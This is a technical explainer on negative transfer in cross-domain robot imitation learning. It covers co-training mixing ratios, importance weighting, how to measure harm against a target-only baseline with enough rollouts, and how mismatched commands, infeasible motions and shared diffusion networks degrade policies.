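# Negative transfer from mismatched demonstrations in imitation learning, and how far adaptive weighting prevents it

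## Imitation learning with demonstrations from another domain

Imitation learning trains a robot or a simulated agent on recordings of a person, or another controller, doing the task. In cross-domain imitation learning, some of the recordings come from another domain, such as a simulator, a different robot or a video of human hands. These recordings are used because they are plentiful, but the robot may also learn motions from them that do not work on it. It can then perform worse than if it had trained only on its own few recordings, an outcome known as negative transfer.

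### Policies and behavior cloning

In a simple example, a robot arm has to push a block to a mark on a table. The state of the arm and block at each moment comprises positions, velocities, masses, friction and points of contact. The robot has no direct access to the state. It has an observation, typically camera images and joint readings, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that an image can reveal an object's shape while leaving its mass or friction uncertain. An action is a command to the arm's controller, such as a new position for the gripper. A policy, written π, maps an observation to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. The transition dynamics, written P(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; here they are the physics of the arm, block and table. Where each step also earns a reward, the return is the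 sum of rewards over a run, often with later rewards discounted by a fixed factor per step. Studies of simulated walking usually report return, while studies of robot arms more often report the share of rollouts (trial runs of the trained policy) in which the robot completes the task.

An imitation learner gets demonstrations, which are sequences of observations with the action the demonstrator took at each one, and usually no reward. Behavior cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy π to predict the action from the observation. *SPACE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) formulates this as maximizing the average of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs of observation o and action a, so the loss is the negative of this average. For a policy that outputs a single action, the usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions.

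A supervised learner assumes that its test inputs resemble its training inputs, but a robot's own actions determine what it observes next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss of performance can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator visits, and the task lasts T steps. An error at step t can carry the robot into a state that no demonstration covers, and it may then keep erring for the remaining T − t steps. Summed over all steps, that comes to roughly εT²/2 mistakes, within the bound of T²ε stated in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the bound allows ten mistakes; if errors did not lead to further errors,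 the expected number would be 0.1. The same paper proposes DAgger, which runs the learned policy, has the expert label the states it actually reaches, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method, but it needs an expert who stays available during training.

Matters can be worse when actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed problems in which the expert is simple and the system itself damps disturbances. Even so, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes a larger error in execution than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. They also found that a more complicated kind of policy can avoid this, as can plain behavior cloning if the demonstrations are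 spread widely enough over the possible states. The second result gives a theoretical reason to want more varied demonstrations, but it concerns data from the same expert in the same system, so it does not justify borrowing data from a different system.

The more complicated policy in most recent robot work is the diffusion policy, described in *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Training adds random noise of a randomly chosen strength to a recorded sequence of actions, then fits a network to predict that noise from the noisy actions, the noise level and the current observation, using mean squared error as the loss. At run time, the policy starts from pure Gaussian noise and removes the predicted noise step by step until a clean sequence of actions remains. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, takes a new observation and repeats the procedure. In one set of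 experiments in *TUCO* (2026), for example, the policy takes in two steps of observation, predicts 16 actions and executes eight.

This indirect procedure helps when there is more than one good way to act. If demonstrators sometimes pass a block on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy that minimizes squared error averages the two routes and hits the block. A diffusion policy can represent both routes, and in the pushing task of Chi and colleagues it commits to one of them in each rollout.

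### How two domains can differ

*Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a domain as a set of states, a set of actions, the transition dynamics and a distribution of starting states, and treats the task as a separate label. A practical definition has to include the task. The target domain is then the robot, environment and task on which the learned policy will be judged, and a source domain is another robot, simulator, environment or body that supplies extra demonstrations.

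Differences in appearance and camera view are the easiest to notice. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, trained policies to push a T-shaped block and, in one series of tests, moved the source camera by about a centimeter and turned it by up to 45 degrees. In another series, they tested a gap in dynamics by misplacing the block's center of mass in the source simulator, by up to 6 cm on a block 16.5 cm tall. The images look the same, but the block turns differently under the same push.

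The demonstrator and the learner can also have different bodies. *UniLatent* (2026) trains a policy on one simulated arm, the Franka Emika Panda, and runs it on two others, the UFactory xArm7 and the Rethink Robotics Sawyer. All three accept a gripper pose and a command to open or close the gripper, but they differ in their links, joint limits, gripper mechanics and appearance. Often the action spaces differ as well. One dataset may record target joint angles while another records gripper displacements, and a video of a human hand contains no robot commands.

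A subtler gap, which camera images would not reveal, is that robots can respond differently to the same motor command. The command is an input to a controller, and the arm often moves less than the command specifies, by an amount that depends on the robot. The same commanded displacement therefore moves a UR5 arm and a Franka Research 3 differently. Lee and colleagues found the problem even between two units of the same model. They recorded a motion of 180 time steps on one Franka arm, then replayed the commands on that arm and on a second one. The position error was 6.3 mm on the original arm and 32.6 mm on the second arm.

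Finally, the task may differ. Wei and colleagues generated source demonstrations in which the robot pushed the block to a goal up to 10 cm from the correct one, and others in which it pushed six objects other than the T.

In practice these gaps occur together. A simulator gets both the lighting and the friction wrong. In the pushing study, the demonstrations also differed in style, because a near-optimal planning program produced the simulated ones and a human operator produced the real ones. To study each gap separately, researchers often use a second simulator in place of the real world. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with three tasks from robosuite, a widely used suite of simulated robot-arm tasks. It uses versions in which only the appearance differs, only the physics differs, or both differ.

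### Why anyone borrows demonstrations

Demonstrations on the target robot are the best data and the most expensive. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of robot data, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, that every hour of them requires the hardware, an operator and someone to reset the scene after each attempt. Failed attempts can also break things. Handheld grippers let people record motions without a robot, video of people at work is cheaper still per hour, and a simulator, once its scenes are built, generates trajectories in parallel at almost no extra cost. Data from each of these sources differs in some respect from data collected on the target robot, and Ye and colleagues describe choosing among them as trading fidelity for scale.

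The resulting imbalance is large. Lei and colleagues had 50 human demonstrations per task in the target domain and about 3,000 in the source domain, which a program had synthesized from another 50 human demonstrations. Lee and colleagues used 20 demonstrations from their Franka arm with 250 from a UR5, and in another test used ten robot demonstrations with 550 from a handheld gripper. Quantity matters partly because errors compound. Wei and colleagues hypothesize that simulated data help by covering states that the real demonstrations missed, which are the states where a cloned policy would otherwise go wrong.

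### Co-training and the mixing ratio

The simplest way to use both datasets is co-training, which trains one policy on source and target demonstrations together. The loss is

L = w × L(target) + (1 − w) × L(source),

where L(target) and L(source) are the average behavior-cloning losses on the two datasets and w, the mixing ratio, lies between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the policy learns from target data alone, at w = 0 from source data alone. One can apply w as a multiplier in the loss or draw each training example from the target data with probability w; Wei and colleagues point out that the two come to the same thing on average.

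If one simply pools the demonstrations and samples them evenly, the sizes of the datasets fix w. With 50 target and 3,000 source demonstrations of similar length,

w = 50 / (50 + 3,000) ≈ 0.016.

With 50 target demonstrations and 3,000 source demonstrations, the natural mixing ratio weights every demonstration equally, so the target domain supplies less than 2 percent of the loss. Raising w, the target domain's share of the weight, to 0.5 gives each target demonstration a weight of 0.5/50 and each source demonstration a weight of 0.5/3,000, so one target demonstration counts as much as 60 source demonstrations.

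Both habits are still in use. Lee and colleagues sampled their 20 Franka and 250 UR5 demonstrations equally, which sets w to 0.5, where pooling would have given 0.07. Some of the experiments in *TUCO* instead sample evenly from the target demonstrations and a selected subset of the source trajectories. Selecting a subset also changes the mixing ratio. With 50 target demonstrations, keeping only 450 of 3,000 source demonstrations raises the natural ratio from 0.016 to 0.1. Papers also differ in which data the coefficient weights, which matters when comparing their numbers. *HyperSim* (2026) uses the same loss but places its coefficient α on the simulated data, so an α slightly below 1 there corresponds to a w slightly above 0 here.

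### Density ratios and importance weights

A single mixing ratio treats all source demonstrations alike. A finer approach is to weight each example separately. The classical weight is a density ratio, which measures how much more often a state-action pair occurs under one distribution than under another.

Suppose a cup can be either upright or on its side, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in each state. The cup is upright 80 percent of the time in the target domain but only 20 percent of the time in the source domain. The density ratio of target to source is therefore 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the upright cup and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the fallen one. If a policy has a loss of 0.1 on upright cups and 0.5 on fallen ones, its average loss is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42 on source data and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 in the target domain. When each source example's loss is multiplied by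 its density ratio, called an importance weight in this role, the source average becomes 0.2 × 4 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.18, which is the correct target value, computed from source data alone.

The example also shows the limits of weighting. Only about 20 of the 100 source demonstrations show an upright cup, but after weighting they carry 80 percent of the total, so the estimate rests on less data than the 100 demonstrations suggest. If the source never showed an upright cup, no weight could make up for it. And with images and seven-jointed arms, nobody knows the two distributions, so the ratio has to be estimated too.

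*Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (Chu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) weights each term of the behavior-cloning objective by a density ratio between the desired behavior and a mixed dataset of good and poor runs. *BEACON* (Zhang, Qi and Yang, 2026) uses the term "importance reweighting" more loosely, since its weights come from an optimization that runs alongside policy training and need not equal any density ratio.

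### From aligning domains to co-training

Most early work tried to translate between domains before imitating. Until about 2019, researchers tended to treat differences of body, dynamics and viewpoint as separate problems. Many of their methods needed paired demonstrations, in which each moment of a source recording has a known counterpart in a target recording, and such pairs are rare. In 2020, Kim and colleagues combined the three problems in one framework that didn't need pairs. Their method uses demonstrations of several other tasks in both domains to learn two maps, one from target states to source states and one from source actions to target actions. To act, the robot converts its state into the corresponding source state, applies the source expert's policy, and converts the resulting action into a target action.

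In *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations*, Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues (2021) then removed the need for the source expert's actions, using only its states. In one of their examples, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learns from demonstrations by Ant, a simulated four-legged body. Both are standard bodies in MuJoCo, a physics engine for jointed bodies and their contacts that is used in much of the research on simulated locomotion.

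By 2022, some methods aligned domains without any target demonstrations. Chu and colleagues point out that these methods often assume the two domains share the same underlying structure, but many different maps between the domains may fit that assumption equally well, and the data are not enough to determine which is right. Methods that learn from matched tasks have better evidence for choosing a map, but they require more data collection. A separate approach, domain randomization, varies a simulator's colors and physics so widely that a policy trained in it should handle the real world as one more variation.

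Co-training takes less preparation because it needs no explicit map between the domains, only actions in a form that one policy can output. The network learns what the two datasets have in common. Co-training also suited the large shared datasets that were becoming available, such as Open X-Embodiment, a collection of demonstrations from many different robots. Ye and colleagues describe the same shift in the training of large robot models, from mostly real-robot recordings to mixtures that include simulation, human video and general web data. Several recent methods still use alignment, adding an alignment term to the co-training loss. But the practical decision has shifted toward how much weight to give each piece of source data, and Zhang and colleagues build their method around choosing which source demonstrations should supervise the target policy.

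## What counts as negative transfer and how to measure it

A claim that source demonstrations made a policy worse needs a baseline. The general description in *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) does not specify one. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) made the comparison exact by comparing the same learning algorithm trained with and without the source data.

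### The definition

Let S be the source data, T the target data and A a learning algorithm, which takes in data and returns a model. The risk R of a model is its expected loss in the target domain. Negative transfer occurs when

R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)),

where ∅ means that the algorithm gets no source data. The left side minus the right side is the negative transfer gap, so a positive gap means harm. For a robot, the sensible risk is the failure rate in rollouts, or the negative of the return. The behavior-cloning loss is a poor substitute because errors compound once the policy is running. A(∅, T) is the target-only baseline: if it succeeds in 60 percent of rollouts and the co-trained policy in 50 percent, the gap is 10 points.

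Measuring negative transfer requires comparing the same algorithm with and without source data. If the comparison were instead between the best possible algorithm that receives source data and the best possible one that does not, negative transfer would be impossible by definition, because the first could always ignore the source data. Comparing a particular algorithm with the best possible target-only algorithm would count a poor algorithm as a case of negative transfer even if it ignored its source data. That gap also can't be measured, since nobody knows the best possible algorithm.

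Wang and colleagues name three factors that decide whether the gap is positive: how far the domains diverge, how much labeled target data there is, and which algorithm is used. They varied all three in image classification. To widen the divergence, they distorted each source image with probability ε and independently replaced its label with a random one, also with probability ε. One classifier, DANN, learns image features that cannot be used to tell which domain an image came from. Its gap rose from −48.7 points at ε = 0 to +1.6 at ε = 0.9 when the source was webcam photos, the target was photos from a better camera, and 10 percent of the target training images were labeled.

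Wrong labels seem to have caused most of the harm. When the researchers distorted every source image but kept the labels correct, DANN beat its target-only baseline by 6.5 points, even with 30 percent of the target images labeled. In imitation learning the label is the action, so the result suggests unsuitable actions are more harmful than unfamiliar images, at least for domains as similar as these two.

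The same source data became less useful as labeled target data increased, because the baseline improved. At ε = 0.9, the gap rose from −28.3 points with no target labels to +1.6 with 10 percent labeled and +10.4 with 50 percent. Source demonstrations that help a robot with ten demonstrations of its own may therefore hurt one with 150. The effect also depended on the algorithm. On one pair of domains, with identical data, an older feature-projection method did 20.5 points worse than its own baseline, while a method that generates images did 7.2 points better than its own.

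The same paper includes an early test of adaptive weighting. A discriminator trained to tell source examples from target examples estimates the density ratio, which is used to weight each source example in the loss. In an ablation with ε = 0.7 and 30 percent of the target images labeled, weighting raised plain DANN's accuracy from 70.4 to 76.3 percent, still below the target-only baseline's 79.5. Variants that also changed or dropped DANN's alignment of the two domains did better, from 79.6 with no alignment to 82.5 for the full method, which aligned both images and labels. With 10 percent labeled, weighting alone beat the baseline.

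### Outcomes that resemble negative transfer

Source data may help less than hoped without causing negative transfer. In the webcam experiment, raising ε from 0 to 0.7 cut accuracy from 99.5 to 73.1 percent, but the target-only baseline had about 50 percent, so the source data still helped.

If a source-only policy fails, the source data are insufficient on their own but may still be useful, so the failure does not show negative transfer either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, source-only policies scored zero on every task, but adding the same demonstrations to the target data usually raised success.

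Bad demonstrations can also come from the target domain. Chu and colleagues include 100 random trajectories in some of their target datasets to represent easily collected, unskilled data. The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute reports a less obvious example in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Some of its demonstrations began with idle frames because an operator started late or the interface loaded slowly, and policies trained on them had trouble starting to move. Removing the frames improved the single-task policies in simulation. The inequality above cannot distinguish this kind of harm from cross-domain harm, since S can be any extra dataset, but the two have different causes and need different remedies. A measure of domain discrepancy may miss a clumsy demonstration on the target robot, and a filter for skill may keep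 an expert demonstration that only works on a different robot. To attribute harm to the domain gap, an experiment therefore needs source demonstrators as skilled as the target ones.

Negative transfer is a loss of performance on the new task, unlike forgetting, which is a loss on an old one. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) measured both on a simulated robot arm that learned a sequence of tasks by reinforcement learning. They defined transfer as the success rate on a task just after learning it, minus the success rate of a learner trained on that task from scratch. They defined forgetting as the later drop in a task's success rate. On a sequence chosen for severe negative transfer, ClonEx, a method that rehearses stored behavior from earlier tasks, had almost no forgetting (0.005) but a transfer score of −0.513. Plain fine-tuning on an easier sequence had much more forgetting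 (0.900) but a transfer score of only −0.096. When a team trains a policy on source data and then fine-tunes it on the target robot, forgetting matters only if someone still needs the source skills.

### Hard cases

Source data can lower success in familiar conditions and raise it in unfamiliar ones, so whether transfer counts as negative can depend on the mix of test conditions. Suppose a target-only policy succeeds 80 percent of the time from familiar starting states and 20 percent from unfamiliar ones, while a co-trained policy succeeds 70 and 50 percent of the time. If nine in ten rollouts start from familiar states, the target-only policy averages 74 percent and the co-trained policy 68 percent, which is negative transfer. If six in ten do, the averages are 56 and 62 percent, and the source data have helped. The averages are equal when 75 percent of rollouts start from familiar states.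 Experimenters should therefore fix the distribution of test conditions before running the rollouts.

Real results partly fit this pattern. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared a policy trained only on real demonstrations with one that also used simulated data, on a pick-and-place task. The two did about equally well in familiar conditions, but with new objects or shifted starting poses, the real-only policy's performance dropped sharply and the co-trained policy held up better. The TRI LBM Team found an outright loss in only one condition. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, a policy pretrained on many tasks and robots and then fine-tuned did worse than a single-task policy; in 89 of 200 rollouts the robot never left its starting pose. This freezing did not appear under changed lighting, textures and camera positions, so an average over both conditions would have hidden the problem.

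A transfer method can also outperform every published alternative and still do worse than no transfer. On two simulated walking tasks, Hopper and Ant, the method of Chu and colleagues outperforms three others but earns a lower mean return than its own version without source knowledge. Comparing transfer methods with each other cannot reveal this problem unless the comparison also includes the target-only baseline.

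The target-only baseline and the policy trained with source data should also get the same tuning procedure and the same tuning budget. Even with the algorithm held fixed, this is more reasonable than using identical settings, because the best number of training steps depends on the amount of data. The TRI LBM Team, for instance, trained its single-task policies for 100,000 steps on real data but fine-tuned its pretrained ones for 30,000. If the target-only policy is poorly tuned, the comparison can miss negative transfer. A poorly tuned mixing ratio can also cause negative transfer: in one stacking test by Zhang and colleagues, a fixed ratio scored slightly below target-only training, and tuning one common source weight more than doubled the score.

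Choosing a setting and reporting its score from the same rollouts biases the score upward. If four mixing ratios all produce policies with a true success rate of 50 percent, and each policy is tested on 20 rollouts, the best of the four will score about 61 percent on average by chance. Testing the chosen setting on a fresh set of rollouts removes this bias.

If the learner fails both with and without source data, the measured gap is zero, but this is weak evidence that the source data is harmless, because a baseline near zero has almost no room to fall. Zero successes in 20 trials is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17 percent. Graded scores help by recording partial progress. The TRI LBM Team counted completed milestones on real tasks such as installing a bicycle brake rotor, and found that the fine-tuned policy always completed part of the task, while the single-task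 policy sometimes completed none of it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines such graded measures with tests that can stop early to reduce the number of rollouts. Partial credit is still only a proxy for finishing the task. An easier task, on which the baseline succeeds about half the time, would leave room for the score to rise or fall.

### How many rollouts a comparison takes

In the stacking test just mentioned, the target-only policy succeeded in 20 percent of 100 rollouts and the fixed-ratio policy in 16 percent. If the rollouts are independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 7, so the result neither establishes nor rules out negative transfer.

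The usual approximation for the number of rollouts per policy, n, needed to tell success rates p₁ and p₂ apart is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80 percent power. For 20 and 16 percent,

n = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.134) / 0.0016 ≈ 1,440.

As a check, the formula gives 353 for 60 against 70 percent, close to the 356 that Gao and colleagues report.

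Robot studies rarely run that many trials. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on robot policies and found that 10 to 20 rollouts per condition was typical and that none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. With 20 rollouts per policy, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would detect a fall in the true success rate from 20 percent to zero only about 37 percent of the time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) discusses an example with 20 evaluations per policy in which an 18-point lead still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the leading policy is worse. In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026), selecting a small subset of test runs was enough to reverse the apparent ranking of two robots.

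Starting both policies from the same initial conditions reduces the number of rollouts needed, because the comparison then depends on the cases where one succeeds and the other fails. To detect a drop in success from 20 to 16 percent, about 980 pairs suffice if the policies disagree on 20 percent of starts, and about 490 if they disagree on 10 percent. The disagreements also show how often a method helps and how often it hurts. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) describes an "editor" that modifies the actions of a frozen, pretrained robot policy. After training on two source tasks, the editor raised success on them from 18 to 87 percent but lowered success on 18 other tasks by 17.56 points, with an interval from 15.22 to 19.83. On those 18 tasks, it turned 4.1 percent of attempts from failure to success and 21.6 percent from success to failure.

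Sequential tests can also reduce the number of trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) adapts the number of trials to the difficulty of the comparison while controlling the error rate, so the experiment ends early when the difference is obvious. Its null hypothesis is that a new policy is no better than the baseline. Testing for negative transfer requires the reverse null hypothesis, that the co-trained policy is no worse than the baseline.

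To show that a method prevents negative transfer, the experimenter has to name the largest tolerable loss and rule out anything bigger. Failing to detect a loss does not show that there is none. If both policies have a true success rate of 50 percent, ruling out a loss of more than five percentage points takes about 1,240 rollouts per policy, at a one-sided 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power.

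All these figures compare two particular trained networks, but the definition is about an algorithm, which produces a different network with each random seed. The TRI LBM Team notes that its intervals, based on 50 real or 200 simulated rollouts per condition, leave out this randomness, which can be large enough to outweigh a small effect. If the success rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of five points, detecting a four-point loss takes about 25 training runs per condition, however many rollouts each network gets.

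### What a fair test reports

A convincing test of adaptive weighting needs five training conditions, all with the same target demonstrations and the same model.

| Training condition | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Target-only, tuned | The baseline that defines negative transfer |
| Source-only | Whether the source data suffice without target data |
| Fixed mixing ratio | The effect of adding source data without adjustment |
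| Tuned mixing ratio | How much one well-chosen number can recover |
| Adaptive weighting | Any further gain from setting weights from the data |

The tuned ratio is the easiest condition to leave out. If adaptive weighting beats a fixed ratio but only equals a tuned one, its advantage is convenience. Wei and colleagues provide a good model for the first four rows. They trained policies with 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations, 500 or 2,000 simulated ones and six mixing ratios, including source-only training, target-only training and the natural ratio. Varying the number of target demonstrations matters because the same source data can go from helping to hurting as the baseline improves.

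Each condition needs several training seeds, and each score needs a confidence interval. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) reports its robot-only baseline task by task with exact 95 percent intervals. For nine successes in 15 trials, such an interval runs from 32 to 84 percent. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to state the experimental conditions, use more than one metric and describe how policies fail. On real hardware, the person scoring the rollouts should not know which policy is running. The TRI LBM Team followed this practice, ran the policies in random order from each starting condition, and used an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places.

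## How mismatched demonstrations make a policy worse

Even a skilled, correctly recorded source demonstration can make the target robot's policy worse. Its commands may move the target robot differently, or it may show a motion that the target robot cannot make. The policy can also get worse when one network is trained on both domains and fails to distinguish them. Reducing the weight of source data helps more with some of these problems than with others.

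### The same command, a different motion

Behavior cloning copies recorded commands, but the same command can move two arms differently. Suppose a source arm covers 90 percent of each commanded displacement and the target arm only 60 percent. To move 9 mm, the source arm needs a command of 10 mm and the target arm needs 15 mm. A policy that minimizes squared error and has no information about which arm it is controlling will output a weighted average of the two commands. With equal weights, that average is 12.5 mm, which moves the target arm 7.5 mm. If a team pools 20 target demonstrations with 250 source demonstrations without reweighting them, the average is about 10.4 mm and the target arm moves 6.2 mm, almost a third less than the intended 9 mm.

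Real arms can differ by more than this. When Lee and colleagues took commands recorded on a UR5 arm and replayed them on a Franka Research 3 (FR3), the position error was between 116 and 170 mm, depending on the task. They also trained a policy to sweep a cloth across a table, using only UR5 demonstrations, and ran it on the FR3. It kept under-reaching and succeeded in none of its 50 rollouts, even though a policy that takes new observations as it moves could in principle make up for short movements.

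The same demonstrations worked once the researchers changed what the policy predicts. In place of the recorded command, they used the displacement that the gripper actually achieved, which is its next pose minus its current one. A small linear model then converts each desired displacement Δp into a command u for the arm in use:

u = W × Δp + b.

The researchers fit W and b to ten short random motions of the target arm, which takes less than a minute, and the model keeps adjusting them during each rollout based on how far the arm actually moves. This change raised success on the cloth task from 0 to 92 percent. Success stayed at zero without the conversion step, because sending the desired displacement as a command also makes the arm stop short.

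The cloth policy was trained on source data only, so its failure is not in itself negative transfer. The researchers also co-trained policies on demonstrations from both arms for three other tasks. The co-trained policies that predicted displacements outperformed those that predicted commands by an average of 30 percent, and they also outperformed policies trained on the FR3 data alone.

Much smaller changes can have the same effect. A policy that predicts commands succeeded in 98 percent of rollouts on one FR3 arm but 18 percent on a second unit of the same model, where a version that predicts displacements succeeded in 84 percent. Making the original arm's controller 1.5 times as stiff cut the command policy's success to zero, because the arm overshot the box it was meant to grasp. Increasing the box's weight from 90 g to 530 g also cut the command policy's success to zero, while the displacement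 policy still succeeded in 92 percent of rollouts.

For this kind of mismatch, a low source weight limits the damage from the wrong commands, but it also discards what the UR5 demonstrations show correctly, such as where the bottle goes. Relabeling the actions keeps that information. However, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a displacement does not capture how hard the gripper pushed, since the same displacement can go with different forces.

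Actions can change their meaning in software too. *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution* (Hu and Huang, 2026) tested a rule-based program that repairs data-processing workflows by choosing among operations with uninformative names such as D0 and D1. The program uses records of past successes to decide which operation to try first. With three trials allowed, the records raised success from 80 to 100 percent while the names kept their meanings. When the researchers reshuffled the meanings, the program with old records solved 70 percent of the tasks, while one that tried the options in turn solved 79 percent. With six trials, both solved every task, so the old records did harm only by wasting trials. Results varied widely among the ten simulated tool sets, so the nine-point gap is only suggestive. A cloned robot policy is worse off than this program because it normally can't test an action before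 using it.

### Motions the learner cannot reproduce

Relabeling does not help if no action of the target robot produces the demonstrated motion. *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies such demonstrations. It defines a step from state s to state s′ as unachievable if P(s′ | s, a) is zero for every action a available to the learner. One of its test environments is a simulated road with two obstacles. In one source version, the left obstacle is a quarter as wide as in the target version, so a demonstrated route can pass through space that the target's obstacle occupies. In another, the car is five times as fast as the target car, which cannot cover as much ground in one step.

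The learners copy sequences of states because they may be unable to perform the demonstrators' actions. The basic method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A discriminator network learns to distinguish the demonstrators' state changes from the learner's, and the learner practices in its own environment to produce state changes that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. Through practice, the learner learns which motions its body can perform. But it is trained only to resemble the demonstrations, so impossible demonstrations can lead it to whatever feasible motion looks most like them, which may be a poor way to do the task.

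The clearest evidence comes from Hopper, a simulated one-legged jumper. Gravity was set to 12 for the learner and to 15, 9.8, 2 and 1 for the demonstrators. Qiu and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations from the two strong-gravity settings fixed and gradually added more from the two weak ones.

| Ratio of demonstrations (gravity 15 : 9.8 : 2 : 1) | Share from weak gravity | Mean return of plain GAIL |
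|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 50% | 2,926 |
| 1 : 1 : 2 : 2 | 67% | 2,845 |
| 1 : 1 : 5 : 5 | 83% | 2,761 |
| 1 : 1 : 10 : 10 | 91% | 2,137 |
| 1 : 1 : 25 : 25 | 96% | 1,083 |
| 1 : 1 : 50 : 50 | 98% | 739 |

The return fell by three quarters even though the useful demonstrations stayed in the training data throughout. The decline was slight until weak-gravity demonstrations outnumbered the others five to one, then steep. A version that sampled demonstrations according to an estimated transferability score stayed close to 3,000 in every mix, so the useful demonstrations were sufficient for that return.

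Results on the other two bodies are less clear. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, plain GAIL scored around 300 in every mix, so the harm was either complete from the start or had another cause. On HalfCheetah, returns varied between about 2,200 and 2,900 with no trend. Even on Hopper, infeasibility may not explain the whole drop, because demonstrators under different gravity also move in different styles, and a single policy has trouble copying several styles at once. The experiments also had no target demonstrations, and therefore no target-only baseline, so they show that more source data can be worse than less, but not that it is worse than none.

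Still, weighting seems best suited to this kind of mismatch. If only some demonstrations are feasible, a learner that can identify the infeasible ones loses little by dropping them.

### A shared network that confuses the domains

Demonstrations can conflict even when each is right for its own robot. In the two-arm example, the policy averaged the commands because it could not distinguish the arms. Lei and colleagues worked out how conflicting demonstrations affect a diffusion policy, which does not average in this way, and when such a policy can keep the domains separate.

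The analysis uses the score function, which gives, at each noise level, the direction in which a small change to the noisy action would raise its probability fastest. A network that predicts the noise also estimates the score, since the two differ only by a negative factor that depends on the noise level. Subtracting the predicted noise therefore moves the action in the direction of the estimated score.

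A policy that fits the co-training loss perfectly follows a blend of the two domains' scores:

score(a, o) = v × score_T(a, o) + (1 − v) × score_S(a, o),

v = w × p_T(a, z) / [w × p_T(a, z) + (1 − w) × p_S(a, z)].

Here a is the noisy action, o is the observation, z is the network's internal representation of the observation, and T and S stand for target and source. The quantity p_T measures how well a and z together match the target data. For each target example, the probability that adding noise to the recorded action would produce a is multiplied by a kernel that is large when z is close to the representation of the recorded observation, and p_T is the average of these products. The quantity p_S is the same average over the source data.

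The formula follows from the fact that the best prediction under squared error is the conditional average. With two datasets, this is a weighted average of the conditional averages within each dataset, where each weight is the probability that the example came from that dataset. So v is the probability that the example is a target example, given the noisy action and the representation, and it depends only partly on the mixing ratio w.

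If the network represents the two domains in separate regions, no source example is near a target observation, so p_S is about zero and v is about one. In this case, which Lei and colleagues call the disjoint regime, source data neither help nor harm the policy.

In the overlapping regime, the network represents source and target observations identically, and v depends only on w and the noisy action. Take the arms again, with a source command of 10 mm, a target command of 15 mm and a mixing ratio of 0.016, the natural ratio for 50 target and 3,000 source demonstrations. At the start of denoising, the noise is so large that the 5 mm difference hardly matters. Then p_T and p_S are about equal, and

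v ≈ 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.984) = 0.016.

The source data therefore supply more than 98 percent of the direction in the first steps. As the noise shrinks, v moves toward zero or one, depending on which command the noisy action is closer to, so the predictions have two peaks, one at each command. When the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 1 mm, v is above 0.999 for a noisy action at 15 mm and nearly zero for one at 10 mm. Over many draws, a perfectly fitted policy reproduces the proportions of the training mix, so it gives the source arm's command 98.4 percent of the time.

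Raising w to 0.5 gives only an even chance that a sampled action sequence suits the target arm. If a rollout needs ten sequences and the policy draws each one independently, all ten will suit the arm in about one rollout in a thousand. This policy sometimes outputs the right command and sometimes outputs the other robot's command in full, whereas a policy that minimizes squared error would be moderately wrong every time.

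Between the extremes lies what Lei and colleagues call structured alignment. The representations are close enough for source examples to inform the policy, yet different enough for target examples to count more. Suppose that, at a target observation, the kernel makes p_T a hundred times as large as p_S at high noise. With w still at 0.016, v becomes

1.6 / (1.6 + 0.984) ≈ 0.62.

The target data now supply most of the direction, even though the mixing ratio hasn't changed. Their influence also varies with the noise level, so some methods use source data only at certain noise levels.

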